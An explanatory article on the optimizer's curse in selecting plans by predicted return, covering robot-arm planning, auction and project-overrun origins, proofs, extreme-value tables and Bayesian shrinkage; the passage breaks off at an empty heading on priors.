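# The optimizer's curse in selecting plans by predicted return

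## What is the optimizer's curse in planning?

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to turn out worse than its estimate. Decision analysts named the effect in work on choices between business projects, but it arises wherever a person or a program ranks options by uncertain estimates and takes the top one, as planning software does. Suppose a robot arm has to push a block onto a mark, and earns reward for every moment the block spends on or near it. The arm's software generates 1,000 sequences of motor commands, runs each through a model of the arm and the block, and adds up the predicted reward. The best sequence scores 92, but the robot collects only 78 when it executes it. When the engineers repeat the exercise from other starting positions, a few runs beat their predictions, but the results fall short on average. This can happen even if the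 model's scores are right on average over the 1,000 sequences, because a sequence whose score is too high is more likely to come top than one whose score is too low.

### Plans, returns and models

A plan here is anything a planner can choose as a whole. It may be a fixed sequence of actions, as with the robot arm, or a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation. A candidate is a plan the planner scores before choosing.

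The true return of a plan is the expected total reward it earns in the real environment, meaning the average over all possible runs. Friction varies and motors are imprecise, so the same commands might earn 75 on one run and 81 on the next. A single bad run may just be bad luck, so it is no evidence of the curse.

Before acting, the robot has only the predicted return, also called the imagined return, which is the total reward that a model estimates for the plan. In much current work the model is a learned world model, which is fitted to data and predicts what follows from actions, and often the reward as well. A common design uses a neural network that takes the present state (such as the positions and speeds of the joints) and an action, and outputs the change in state. The planner adds this change to the state, feeds the result back in with the next action, and repeats this to the end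 of the plan, summing the rewards. *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (2026) writes out the planning problem both with the states that the true dynamics produce and with the states that the network predicts. The planner can solve only the second form, though the robot's owner cares about the first.

Errors can also come from the reward. In some systems, engineers write the reward function, so the model's errors are limited to predicting motion. In others, such as the agent in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), a second network predicts the reward from the first network's predicted observations, so a mistake in either network can make a plan score too high.

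### From scores to an action

The simplest planner, random shooting, draws action sequences at random, computes the predicted return of each and keeps the sequence with the highest, as the robot arm did. For simplicity, *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) uses this method with a learned model. The number of candidates varies widely. The agent trained on human feedback scores 128 sequences of 100 steps, each a random number of turns to one side followed by forward moves. A driving agent in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) scores only 15, some written in advance, such as driving straight or braking.

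The cross-entropy method (CEM) begins the same way but continues for several rounds. In each round, it keeps the highest-scoring sequences, fits the mean and variance of a new sampling distribution to them, then draws and scores new sequences from that distribution. The samples come to concentrate in a region where the model predicts high returns, and the planner takes either the best sample or the mean of the last distribution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) uses CEM instead of random shooting because CEM samples closer to actions that have already scored well.

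Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) draws noisy variations on a current plan and averages them, with weights that rise exponentially with the score. The averaged plan still leans towards high-scoring samples, and so towards those whose errors happened to be favourable. A setting called the temperature controls how steeply the weights rise. If they rise very steeply, MPPI comes close to picking the top sample. If they are almost equal, it takes close to a plain average and hardly selects at all.

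Most of these systems execute only the first action of the plan they have chosen, observe the resulting state, and run the whole search again from there. Engineers call this model predictive control. Replanning from up-to-date states keeps the model's errors from accumulating (*Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning*, 2018). Some planners replan less often. The driving agent, for example, executes four actions before it searches again.

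Replanning limits how long the robot follows a bad plan, but every new search still selects the plan with the highest score. Replanning also makes the curse harder to detect. The reward the robot collects over an hour comes from the opening moves of many different plans, and none of their predicted returns is a forecast of that total. Measuring the shortfall properly requires executing a chosen plan to its end from the state in which the planner chose it, either in the real environment or in a simulator.

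### Three numbers, two differences

Suppose that the engineers, out of curiosity, ran all 1,000 sequences many times over and so learned the true return of each. They would then have three numbers that are easy to run together:

- the predicted return of the chosen plan, which was 92;
- the true return of the chosen plan, which turns out to be 78;
- the true return of the best candidate, which turns out to be 84 and belongs to a different sequence, one that the model had scored at 88.

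The gap between the first two numbers, 14 points, is the disappointment on this occasion, which is the chosen plan's predicted return minus its true return. Expected disappointment is the average of this difference over many choices of the same kind. The gap between the last two numbers, 6 points, is the regret, which is the best candidate's true return minus the chosen plan's true return.

Disappointment can occur without regret. If all 1,000 sequences had the same true return, regret would be zero whichever one the robot took, but the top score would still be too high on average. If the model added ten points to every score, the ranking and the regret would stay the same, while disappointment would grow by ten. That extra ten would be ordinary bias, present before any selection, and the optimizer's curse would add to it. Regret also covers only the plans on the list, so a planner that picks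 the best of 1,000 clumsy sequences has no regret in this sense, even if there is a much better plan that it did not score.

The remaining comparison, between the 92 and the 84, matters when a program must estimate the value of the best available option rather than identify that option. The maximum estimator uses the largest of several estimates to estimate the largest true value. Here it is 8 points too high, which is the disappointment minus the regret. Q-learning, which learns the value of actions from experience, uses this estimator at every update.

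An engineer rarely knows all three numbers. The planner outputs the predicted return, and the engineer can measure the chosen plan's true return by running it enough times. Finding the true return of the best candidate requires also testing the plans that the planner rejected.

### Oil leases, capital projects and the name

The idea came from the oil business, where three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, noted in 1971 that companies bidding for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had found plenty of oil and gas but were earning less on their investment than they had intended. They suggested that "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize". *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) quotes these words and then derives the same result from a formal model. A company's estimates could be correct on average for all the tracts it bid on but too high for the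 ones it won.

Economists call this the winner's curse, and Thaler (1988) distinguishes two versions of it in *The Winner's Curse*. In the first, the winner bids more than the tract is worth and loses money. In the second, the tract is worth less than the winner's experts estimated, so the winner is disappointed even if the deal turns a profit. Thaler also reports a classroom demonstration by Bazerman and Samuelson, who auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students in 48 sealed-bid auctions. The students' average guess at the value was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

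The second version is close to what happens to the robot arm, but in an auction for drilling rights several bidders each make one estimate of the same object, whereas a single planner makes one estimate for each of many different plans. The planner has no rivals to outguess and pays no price that depends on a bid, so only the statistical half of auction theory applies. Capen and his colleagues wrote that a bidder who wins a tract against 50 others should feel "ill," and a planner should have some of the same suspicion about a plan that has beaten 999 others.

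In 1974, Brown applied the argument to investment decisions within a firm. If a company considers many capital projects and funds only a few, net revenues will tend to fall below projections, even if the projections are unbiased across all the projects considered. In their 1984 work on organisations, Harrison and March called this gap postdecision surprise and showed that it results from great uncertainty, many alternatives, or both. Thaler gives the example of a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more people it interviews, the better the person it hires, but the more likely that person is to fall short of the department's expectations.

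The present name dates from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which stated the effect for decision analysis in general. It showed that an analyst who takes unbiased value estimates at face value and selects the highest should expect the chosen alternative to be worth less than its estimate. Smith and Winkler attributed this disappointment to the selection, not to any inherent bias in the estimates, and thought it might help explain why managers come to distrust such analyses. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, recalls a paper with much the same content, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", which the post's author co-wrote and which came out a year after Smith and Winkler's.

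### How much of the disappointment in real projects comes from selection?

Large projects regularly disappoint. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, cite earlier research in which 90% of large transport projects worldwide ran over budget, by 27.6% on average. The usual explanation is that forecasters are too optimistic, or that promoters understate costs to get a project approved. Either would bias the estimates before any selection. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö investigated how much of the disappointment comes from such bias and how much from selection alone.

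The data cover 5,610 highway construction projects that California's Department of Transportation, Caltrans, put out to tender between 2000 and 2014. Contractors submitted 32,619 bids, just under six per project, and Caltrans normally took the lowest. For Caltrans, each bid is an estimate of what the job will cost with that contractor, so choosing the lowest bid is equivalent to choosing the highest predicted return. The contractors may also suffer a winner's curse, which the study leaves aside. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion, but the final payments came to $27.65 billion, an overrun of $2.77 billion, or about 11%.

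The 131 projects that drew a single bid can be used to estimate how much of that sum comes from bias. With one bid there is nothing to select, so any average gap between bid and final cost must be bias. On this evidence, every bid would have to rise by 2.7% to be right on average. Applying that adjustment to all the projects accounts for 24% of the overrun. In a statistical model of how the contractors' true costs vary within each project, selection accounts for a further 67%, which leaves 9% unexplained.

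The 95% intervals around these figures are wide, from 0 to 45% for bias and from 49 to 82% for selection. The division also assumes that bids have the same average bias in contested tenders as in uncontested ones, which is disputable. If contractors who expect rivals bid further below the likely cost, the method will count some of that difference as selection. The model also treats the errors in different bids as independent, which they may not be, since every contractor works from the same list of quantities drawn up by Caltrans engineers. Even so, the lower end of the range for selection is about half of the overrun, so these assumptions would have to be substantially wrong for selection to be a minor cause.

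The study also shows why people blame optimism for disappointment. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö simulated 100 decisions with a built-in bias that accounted for 44% of the total disappointment. When they estimated that share as analysts often do, by comparing estimates with outcomes for the selected alternatives only, they got 100%. Their own method, which also uses the estimates for the rejected alternatives, gave 49%. An engineer who checks a robot's predictions only for the plans it executed can make the same mistake, and may try to correct a general optimism that the model does not have.

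## Why is the winning estimate too high, and by how much?

The winning estimate is too high on average because it is at least as high as the truly best plan's estimate, which is right on average, and the chosen plan can't be worth more than the best one. The excess depends on the number of candidates, the spread of their errors, the real differences between them, and how much of the error they share.

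### The proof in three steps

Suppose a planner has N candidate plans, each with a fixed true return, and the model's estimates are unbiased. This means that if engineers refitted the model many times on fresh data, its predicted returns for any one plan would average to that plan's true return. That is a stronger condition than being right on average over the list. A model that underestimated every good plan and overestimated every bad one could still be right on average over the list, but its highest estimate need not be too high.

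Each plan has a predicted return V and a true return μ. The chosen plan has the highest V, and the best plan has the highest μ.

1. V(chosen) is at least V(best), because the planner takes the highest score on a list that includes the best plan.
2. The average of V(best) is μ(best), because the estimate for that plan is unbiased.
3. μ(best) is at least μ(chosen), because no candidate has a higher true return than the best one.

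The winning score therefore averages at least μ(best), and the chosen plan's true return averages at most μ(best). Expected disappointment is the first average minus the second, so it cannot be negative.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, writes the same argument as a chain of differences that holds on every single occasion:

V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(chosen) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

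For the robot arm, the three differences were 14, 8 and 4 points. The 4-point difference is the error in one particular plan's score. Which plan that is does not depend on the scores, so the error averages zero over many refits. The disappointment is never smaller than this error, so the average disappointment cannot be below zero.

The argument holds whatever the shape of the errors' distributions, and whether or not the errors are independent or equally large. It also holds if the estimates for the other plans are biased, as long as the best plan's estimate is not too low on average.

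*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives the same result differently, for companies that test several treatments in an experiment and deploy the top scorer. It splits the disappointment into the amount by which the top score exceeds the best true value, and the regret, which is the amount by which the best true value exceeds the deployed treatment's true value. Regret is never negative. The excess is never negative on average, because the average of a convex function, such as the maximum, is at least the function of the averages (Jensen's inequality).

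### When is the bias more than zero?

The proof allows the bias to be exactly zero. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) shows that, with unbiased estimates, the maximum estimator has zero bias if and only if every plan that is truly best has the highest estimate, alone or tied, with probability one. Otherwise, the bias is strictly positive.

To prove this, he takes one of the truly best plans. Its score equals the maximum when it comes top and is below the maximum otherwise. Over all occasions its score averages the best true value, so the maximum must average more than that if the plan ever fails to come top.

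So noise alone is not enough to produce the curse. If the errors never exceed 2 points in either direction and the best plan is more than 4 points ahead of the rest, it wins every time and its score remains unbiased. If two plans tie for best, avoiding bias is much harder, because both must come top every time, which requires the model to make the same error on both. Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so there is always some chance that the best plan loses, unless the model makes the same error on every plan. The bias is then positive, though it may be tiny.

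### How an unbiased estimate becomes biased by winning

An unbiased estimate of a plan's return is right on average over all occasions, whether the plan wins or loses. But a plan is more likely to win when its return is overestimated, so the estimate is too high on average when the plan wins.

Ben-Haim reproduces an example from *The optimizer's curse* in which two plans are each worth 80, and a model scores each of them at 70 or 90 with equal probability, independently of the other. The four combinations of scores are equally likely, and the higher score is 90 in three of them and 70 in one. The winning score averages 85, which is 5 points too high.

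Each of the two plans wins half the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. A plan's score averages 85 when it wins and 75 when it loses. The overall average is 80, so an engineer who checks the scores of all candidates will find no bias, but the planner acts only on the winning scores.

The same bias arises when a single new candidate must pass a test before anyone adopts it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test questions. They consider a rewrite that lowers the true score by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. The measurement is unbiased and shows the rewrite to be worse in about 84% of cases. In the other 16%, the system adopts the rewrite, and the measurement error averages 1.53 standard deviations. The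 system therefore records an average gain of 0.53 standard deviations for the rewrites it adopts, although each one causes a true loss of 1.

### Many equally good plans

The effect is easiest to calculate when all N plans have the same true return and the errors in their estimates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The planner then picks the plan with the largest error, so the expected disappointment is the average value of the largest of the N errors.

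The largest of N errors is below a given value only if all N errors are below it. If the errors are independent and each has probability F of being below that value, the probability that they all are is F^N. A single error is below 3.2 in 99.93% of cases, but the chance that 1,000 independent errors are all below 3.2 is about one half.

There is no simple exact formula for the average of the maximum, but numerical integration gives it to any accuracy. Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's values for up to ten candidates. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* fits a polynomial to exact values, which gives 2.51 for 100 candidates. For the longer lists, the table uses the formula (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴ from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. It covers lists of up to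 100 million.

| Number of plans | Mean winning score | √(2 ln N) | Excess of √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 75% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 62% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 5.26 | 8% |

These numbers are multiples of the standard deviation of the model's errors. If the robot arm's 1,000 sequences were all equally good and that standard deviation were 5 points, the winning score would be about 16 points too high on average. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the overestimate, whereas going from a thousand candidates to a million raises it by only half.

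In a simulation by van Hasselt, a website divides 100,000 visitors equally among 1,000 advertisements, each with a true click rate of 50%. With 100 visitors per advertisement, an observed click rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so going by the table, the highest observed rate should be about 16 points too high. Van Hasselt found an overestimate of more than 15 points. With only 10 advertisements and the same 100,000 visitors, the standard deviation would be half a point and the overestimate about 0.8 points. When the amount of data is fixed, adding options therefore increases the overestimate in two ways, since there are more errors to choose from and the errors are larger.

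The table assumes independent candidates, so it does not apply to an adaptive search such as CEM, which draws later candidates close to earlier high scorers.

### The approximation √(2 ln N)

Writers on this subject often use √(2 ln N) for the average maximum of N normal errors. The ratio between them approaches 1 as N grows, but slowly, as the table shows. An engineer using the approximation to correct the best of ten scores would subtract 39% too much. The error is still noticeable on long lists. 苏剑林 (2025), in *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables*, drew 4,096 normal values 10,000 times, and the maximum averaged 3.63, while the approximation gives 4.08.

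The approximation is high because it is really an upper bound, for which 苏剑林 sets out a short proof. For any positive number t, the exponential of t times the largest error is one of the N exponentials of t times each error, so it is at most their sum. That sum averages N·exp(t²/2). By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of t times the average maximum is no larger. Taking logarithms gives

average maximum ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2

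and the right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N). The proof replaces a maximum by a sum, which is wasteful on a short list, where several of the exponentials may be of similar size. The replacement is valid whether or not the errors are independent, however, so √(2 ln N) is a safe ceiling for correlated normal errors too.

### Real differences between plans

For a given set of errors, the disappointment is greatest when the plans are equally good. The disappointment is the error in the chosen plan's score, so it can't exceed the largest error on the list. The planner picks the plan with that largest error if all the plans are equally good, but may pick one with a smaller error if that plan is actually better.

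*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates this with three plans whose true values are −Δ, 0 and Δ, and whose scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Because of an error in the simulation, the expected disappointments it reported were wrong for every Δ above zero. Smith and Winkler published new figures in *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse" (2007), and the table below gives a selection of them.

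| Separation Δ | Disappointment as printed in 2006 (wrong) | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The expected disappointment shrinks as separation grows, as the 2006 paper claimed, but much more slowly than its original numbers indicated. At a separation of 1.0, it is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 originally published. At 2.0, where the planner finds the best plan 92% of the time, it is 0.21 rather than 0.05. Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years after the correction, still reproduce the original figure.

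The simulation behind the wrong column probably subtracted the value of the best plan from the winning score, instead of the value of the chosen plan. At a separation of 1.0, the winning score averages 1.22 and the best plan is worth 1, so the difference is 0.22, which matches the misprinted figure. The missing 0.32 is then the average regret, in line with the identity that Berman and colleagues derive. Adding it to 0.22, the bias of the maximum estimator, gives the expected disappointment of 0.54.

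A planner with 1,000 candidates rarely faces three evenly spaced plans. Hu and Tang give a formula for a more typical list, in which the true values themselves follow a normal distribution. If the true values have standard deviation s and the independent errors have standard deviation e, the winner's score lies above the average score by √(s² + e²) times the table's figure for N. A share s²/(s² + e²) of this lead is real merit, and the remaining e²/(s² + e²) is error. The expected disappointment is the share that is error, or

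(mean winning score for N) × e²/√(s² + e²)

With 1,000 candidates and e = 1, the expected disappointment is 3.24 if the plans are equally good, 2.29 if their true values vary as much as the errors, and 1.45 if they vary twice as much. Differences in true value reduce the disappointment less here than on Smith and Winkler's short list because a list of 1,000 nearly always contains several plans close to the best, and errors can easily determine which of them has the highest estimate. If the true returns of a robot arm's plans and the errors in predicting them both have a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected disappointment is about 11 points, compared with 16 if the plans were all equally good.

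Hu and Tang tested the formula on rewrites by several Qwen language models, using 600 questions that the systems had not seen. They picked the best of each group of rewrites on some of the questions and used the rest to measure how much of its lead over the group's average was real. When they picked on 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead was real, depending on the task and model. Over nine settings and several numbers of questions, the formula's predicted share was off by 6.4 percentage points on average. This is good agreement, but the formula overestimated the real share when the quality of the rewrites was far from normally distributed. A few rewrites were disastrous, which increases the spread of true values without making it easier to tell which of the top rewrites is best. A planner that samples motor commands at random will have the same problem if some of them knock the block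 off the table, because those sequences raise s even though they would never be picked.

### Errors that all plans have in common

So far the errors have been independent, but in practice a model's errors on different plans often have a common source. If the model underestimates the friction between block and table, it will predict too much movement for every plan that pushes the block. Smith and Winkler give the example of choosing how to develop an oil field, where the value estimates for all the options depend on the same guess at how much oil there is.

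An error that is equal for all plans doesn't change their ranking. Hu and Tang model this by writing each error as the sum of a common part and an individual part. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and any two of them have correlation r, the common part has variance r and the individual part has variance 1 − r. Of the two parts, only the individual one affects the ranking, and its standard deviation is √(1 − r). For equally good plans, the expected disappointment is therefore √(1 − r) times the table's figure. With 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.9, it falls from 3.24 to about 1.02.

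Correlation reduces the expected disappointment even more if the plans also differ in true value, because the individual errors become small relative to the real differences. When the true values have a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the expected disappointment from 2.29 to about 0.31.

Correlations in real systems may be lower. Hu and Tang's experiments measured rewrites of a single instruction against the same current version on the same questions. The individual part made up 44% to 60% of the error variance, which corresponds to correlations between 0.40 and 0.56. If the rewrites were equally good, these correlations would reduce the overestimate to between 66% and 77% of what independent errors produce.

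The error shared by all the plans remains in the forecast. At a correlation of 0.9, its standard deviation is 0.95, almost as large as the expected disappointment from selecting among 1,000 equally good plans, so on any single occasion it can easily outweigh or hide the curse. It averages to zero only over many different models. An engineer who uses one fitted model all year will get the same friction error in every forecast, and it will look like ordinary bias.

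Negative correlation between the errors increases the bias. In the example of the two plans worth 80, perfect positive correlation would make the winning score 70 half the time and 90 half the time, with no bias. If instead one plan always scored 90 when the other scored 70, the winning score would always be 10 points too high, twice the average excess under independence. *Allocating Variance to Maximize Expectation* (2025) includes a proof that, for normal errors with given means and variances, correlation can raise the expected maximum to at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times its value under independence, provided the list also includes an option known to be worth zero.

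### Plans with unequal noise

Models are usually more accurate on some plans than on others. Plans with noisier estimates then win too often, even though each estimate is unbiased. For example, suppose ten plans are equally good, but the estimates for nine have an error standard deviation of 1 and the estimate for the tenth has an error standard deviation of 3. The tenth plan ranks first about 31% of the time, compared with 10% if all the estimates were equally noisy. When it wins, its estimate is about 3.3 too high on average, compared with about 1.5 when one of the others wins. Across all choices, the winning estimate is about 2.1 too high on average, up from 1.54 if all ten had an error standard deviation of 1.

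The noisy plan can be chosen more often than any other plan even if it is worse. If its true return is one point lower than that of the other nine, it still ranks first in about 21% of cases. It also ranks last very often, but that doesn't affect a planner that selects only the top-ranked plan. Such a planner might do better to lower the estimates of noisy plans before ranking them.

A single figure for the error spread can be misleading here. The average error variance of the ten plans is 1.8, or a standard deviation of 1.34, which by the table gives an expected disappointment of 2.06. This is close to the correct 2.1 only because the calculation covers all choices together. When the noisy plan wins, 2.06 understates the expected disappointment by more than a third.

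### Heavy tails

The normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare. Distributions with heavier tails produce them more often, even with the same standard deviation. The difference hardly matters when the list of plans is short, but it grows as the list gets longer. If errors follow a double-exponential (Laplace) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the mean winning score among ten equally good plans is 1.58, compared with 1.54 for normal errors. Among 1,000 plans, it is 4.80, compared with 3.24. For Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model for data with occasional wild values, the mean winning score among 1,000 plans is about 8 at the same standard deviation.

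The error distribution also affects how fast the mean winning score grows with N. The score grows roughly like the square root of ln N for normal errors, like ln N for Laplace errors, and like the cube root of N for errors from a t distribution with three degrees of freedom. *Tight Asymptotics of Extreme Order Statistics* covers the extreme case where the errors have a finite mean but possibly infinite variance. The expected maximum then still grows more slowly than N, but it can come arbitrarily close to that rate.

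Extrapolating from typical errors to rare ones is risky. An engineer who has executed 200 plans can estimate the standard deviation of the model's errors quite well, but has little information about errors that occur once in a thousand plans. When the planner chooses among 1,000 candidates, those rare errors largely determine the winning score.

### An upper bound for any distribution

Van Hasselt cites a 1985 result by Aven that bounds the bias of the maximum estimator without assuming anything about the shape of the errors. For N plans, the bias is at most √((N − 1)/N × Σσᵢ²), where σᵢ² is the variance of the error in plan i's estimate. Since the disappointment never exceeds the largest error, the same bound applies to expected disappointment. If every error has a standard deviation of 1, the bound is √(N − 1), which is 3 for ten plans and 31.6 for 1,000.

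The bound is far above the figure of 3.24 for normally distributed errors, but some error distributions reach it. Suppose that each time the model scores 1,000 equally good plans, it overestimates one, picked at random, by 31.6 and underestimates each of the others by about 0.03. Each plan's estimate is then unbiased and has a standard deviation of 1, but the winning estimate is always 31.6 too high.

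The errors in this example are dependent, since exactly one plan is overrated each time. Van Hasselt describes the bound as tight for independent, identically distributed estimates, citing Arnold and Groeneveld's *Bounds on Expectations of Linear Systematic Statistics Based on Dependent Samples* (1979), but their result is for observations that may be dependent. Independent errors with a common distribution have a smaller upper bound, (N − 1)/√(2N − 1), which is 22.3 for 1,000 plans. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* also lists this bound.

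More information about the candidates narrows the range further. Bertsimas, Natarajan and Teo (2004), in *Tight Bounds On Expected Order Statistics*, show how to compute the lowest possible upper bound on the expected maximum from the means and variances alone, and how to use the covariances if they are known. *Expectation bounds on linear estimators from dependent samples* improves on Aven's formula by subtracting a term for the variance of the average error, which is large when the plans share much of their error. For 1,000 equally good plans whose errors have a correlation r of 0.9, this reduces the bound from 31.6 to about 10. The bound shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r), as it does for normal errors.

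## Does the bias change which plan to choose?

The bias changes the choice only if the planner has reason to trust some scores less than others, or to expect more of some plans before scoring them. Otherwise, the plan with the top score is still the best bet, though its score is too high. The Columbia blog post *The optimizer's curse* assumes this case when it says the bias harms the forecast and not the decision. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal warns that ranking by raw estimates can also bias which option comes top, which is true when some estimates are noisier than others.

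### When only the forecast is wrong

Suppose the same random procedure generated all of the robot arm's 1,000 sequences, so the engineers have no reason to prefer any of them before seeing the scores. Suppose also that the model's errors tend to be equally large on every sequence. One sequence then scores 92 and another 88. Error probably raised the 92 more than the 88, but that rarely explains the whole difference. If a higher score is evidence of a higher true return, the sequence that scored 92 has the higher expected return, and the robot should execute it, though the engineers should expect a return below 92.

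The sequence that scored 92 may still not be the best one, and the robot's regret of 6 points is due to noise. If the robot has only the scores to choose by, no other rule would do better on average.

### Shrinking a score towards a prior

In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler proposed treating each score as noisy evidence and combining it with what the analyst believed beforehand. The analyst needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true returns before any scoring, and a distribution for the score a plan will receive given its true return. Bayes' rule combines these with the observed scores to give a posterior distribution for each plan's true return. The analyst then ranks the plans by posterior mean and uses the winner's posterior mean as the forecast.

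If both distributions are normal, the posterior mean is a weighted average. For a plan with score V, prior mean m, prior standard deviation s and error standard deviation e,

posterior mean = (e² × m + s² × V) / (s² + e²)

The score's weight is s²/(s² + e²), which is also the share of the winner's lead that is real in Hu and Tang's formula. With a perfect model, e is zero and the posterior mean equals the score. If the model is very noisy, the posterior mean stays close to the prior mean whatever the score. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, although it raises scores that are below the prior mean.

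When m, s and e are the same for every plan, the formula compresses all the scores towards m and leaves their order alone.

### Why the expected disappointment becomes zero

*The optimizer's curse* includes a proof that choosing by posterior means removes the expected disappointment. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short version, which takes three steps:

1. Fix the whole set of scores. This also fixes every posterior mean, and therefore the choice.
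2. Given those scores, the chosen plan's true return averages exactly its posterior mean, by the definition of a posterior mean. This step requires the prior and the error distribution to be correct.
3. The expected disappointment is therefore zero for every possible set of scores, so it is zero overall.

The same reasoning shows that choosing by posterior mean improves decisions, a point that *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds to Smith and Winkler's result. Given the scores, the plan with the highest posterior mean has the highest expected true return, so choosing by raw scores does at best equally well on average.

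This result is consistent with the earlier proof that unbiased estimates lead to disappointment, because the two proofs average over different things. An unbiased score is right on average over many scorings of a plan whose true return is fixed, whereas a posterior mean is right on average over all the true returns that could lie behind a fixed set of scores. Smith and Winkler prefer the second average because a planner knows the scores when it chooses but doesn't know the true returns. Senn (2008), a statistician commenting on inflated research findings, compares confusing the two to concluding that Europeans are Greek because Greeks are European.

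In the robot arm example, there are 1,000 sequences, and the true returns and the errors each have a standard deviation of 5 points. The winning score is then about 23 points above the list's mean on average. The posterior mean gives the score a weight of one half, so the winner's posterior mean averages about 11.5 points above the list's mean, and so does its true return.

### A reversal

Suppose the planner has two plans, and its prior for each has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. Plan A scores 10, with an error standard deviation of 1, and plan B scores 12, with an error standard deviation of 5.

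For A, the weight on the score is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, and the posterior mean is 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5. For B, the weight is 9/(9 + 25), or about 0.26, and the posterior mean is about 6.9. The planner should choose A, although B has the higher score. B would need a score of 22 to match A's posterior mean. If the errors are independent, A has about an 83% chance of being the better plan.

The reversal depends on the difference in noise. If B's error standard deviation were below about 2.2, B's score of 12 would be reliable enough to win. It also depends on the prior. With the same prior mean but a prior standard deviation above 7.7, scores of 12 would be common among genuinely good plans, and the planner should choose B. It should also choose B if the prior mean were above about 9.2, because B's score, being noisier, would then lose less by shrinkage, or even gain from it. (A pessimistic lower bound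 would also demote B, by subtracting an allowance for its noise without using a prior mean.)

In the example, the planner knows how noisy each score is. If it does not, an extreme score can be a sign that the score is unreliable. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 on 95% of plans and 20 on the other 5%, and the planner cannot tell which plans are which. With the same prior as before, a plan that scores 12 has a posterior mean of 10.8, but a plan that scores 20 has a posterior mean of only 5.4. A true return of 20 would be five standard deviations above the prior mean, so a large error is a much more likely explanation for that score.

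All plans in this case have the same prior and the same error distribution, yet the plan with the top score is not the best choice, because beyond a certain point a higher score is evidence of a mistake in the prediction. This can't happen when the errors are normal and their size is known. Denrell and Liu made a similar argument about people in 2012, in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*.

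### Does a Bayesian need to correct for selection?

The traditional adjustment for selection would reduce a score of 92 more if the plan were the best of 1,000 than if it had been picked in advance. The posterior mean is the same in both cases, because its formula includes neither the number of candidates nor the other plans' scores. Dawid pointed out this consequence of Bayesian inference in 1994. His reason, as Senn (2008) reports in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, is that a posterior distribution already reflects all the data, so it makes no difference whether the analyst picked an option beforehand or because of its high score. The optimizer's curse seems to require the adjustment that the Bayesian leaves out.

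Senn illustrates the point with a simulation of drug compounds. The true effects have a variance of 1 and the measurement errors a variance of 4, so the weight on a measurement should be 0.2. Each of 1,000 runs generates ten compounds. In half the runs he picks one at random, and in the other half he picks the one with the highest measurement. For each group, he then fits a line that predicts the true effect from the measurement. The slope is 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. The winners have higher measurements and higher true effects, but a measurement of a given size predicts about the same true effect in both groups.

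The paradox goes away because shrinking the scores toward the prior mean already corrects for selection. The shrinkage weight is the same for every list, but the winning score rises with the number of candidates, so the reduction in points rises too. With Senn's variances, the best of ten measurements averages 3.4 and shrinks by 2.8, while the best of 1,000 averages 7.2 and shrinks by 5.8. These reductions equal the expected disappointment of someone who takes the winning scores at face value. An engineer who shrinks the scores and then subtracts more for selection corrects twice, and the forecasts will be too low.

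Senn explains why the other candidates are irrelevant when the prior is known. Someone who really knows the distribution of true effects has, in a sense, already compared each compound with an infinite population of others, so comparing it with nine more from that population adds no information.

### Are the priors invented?

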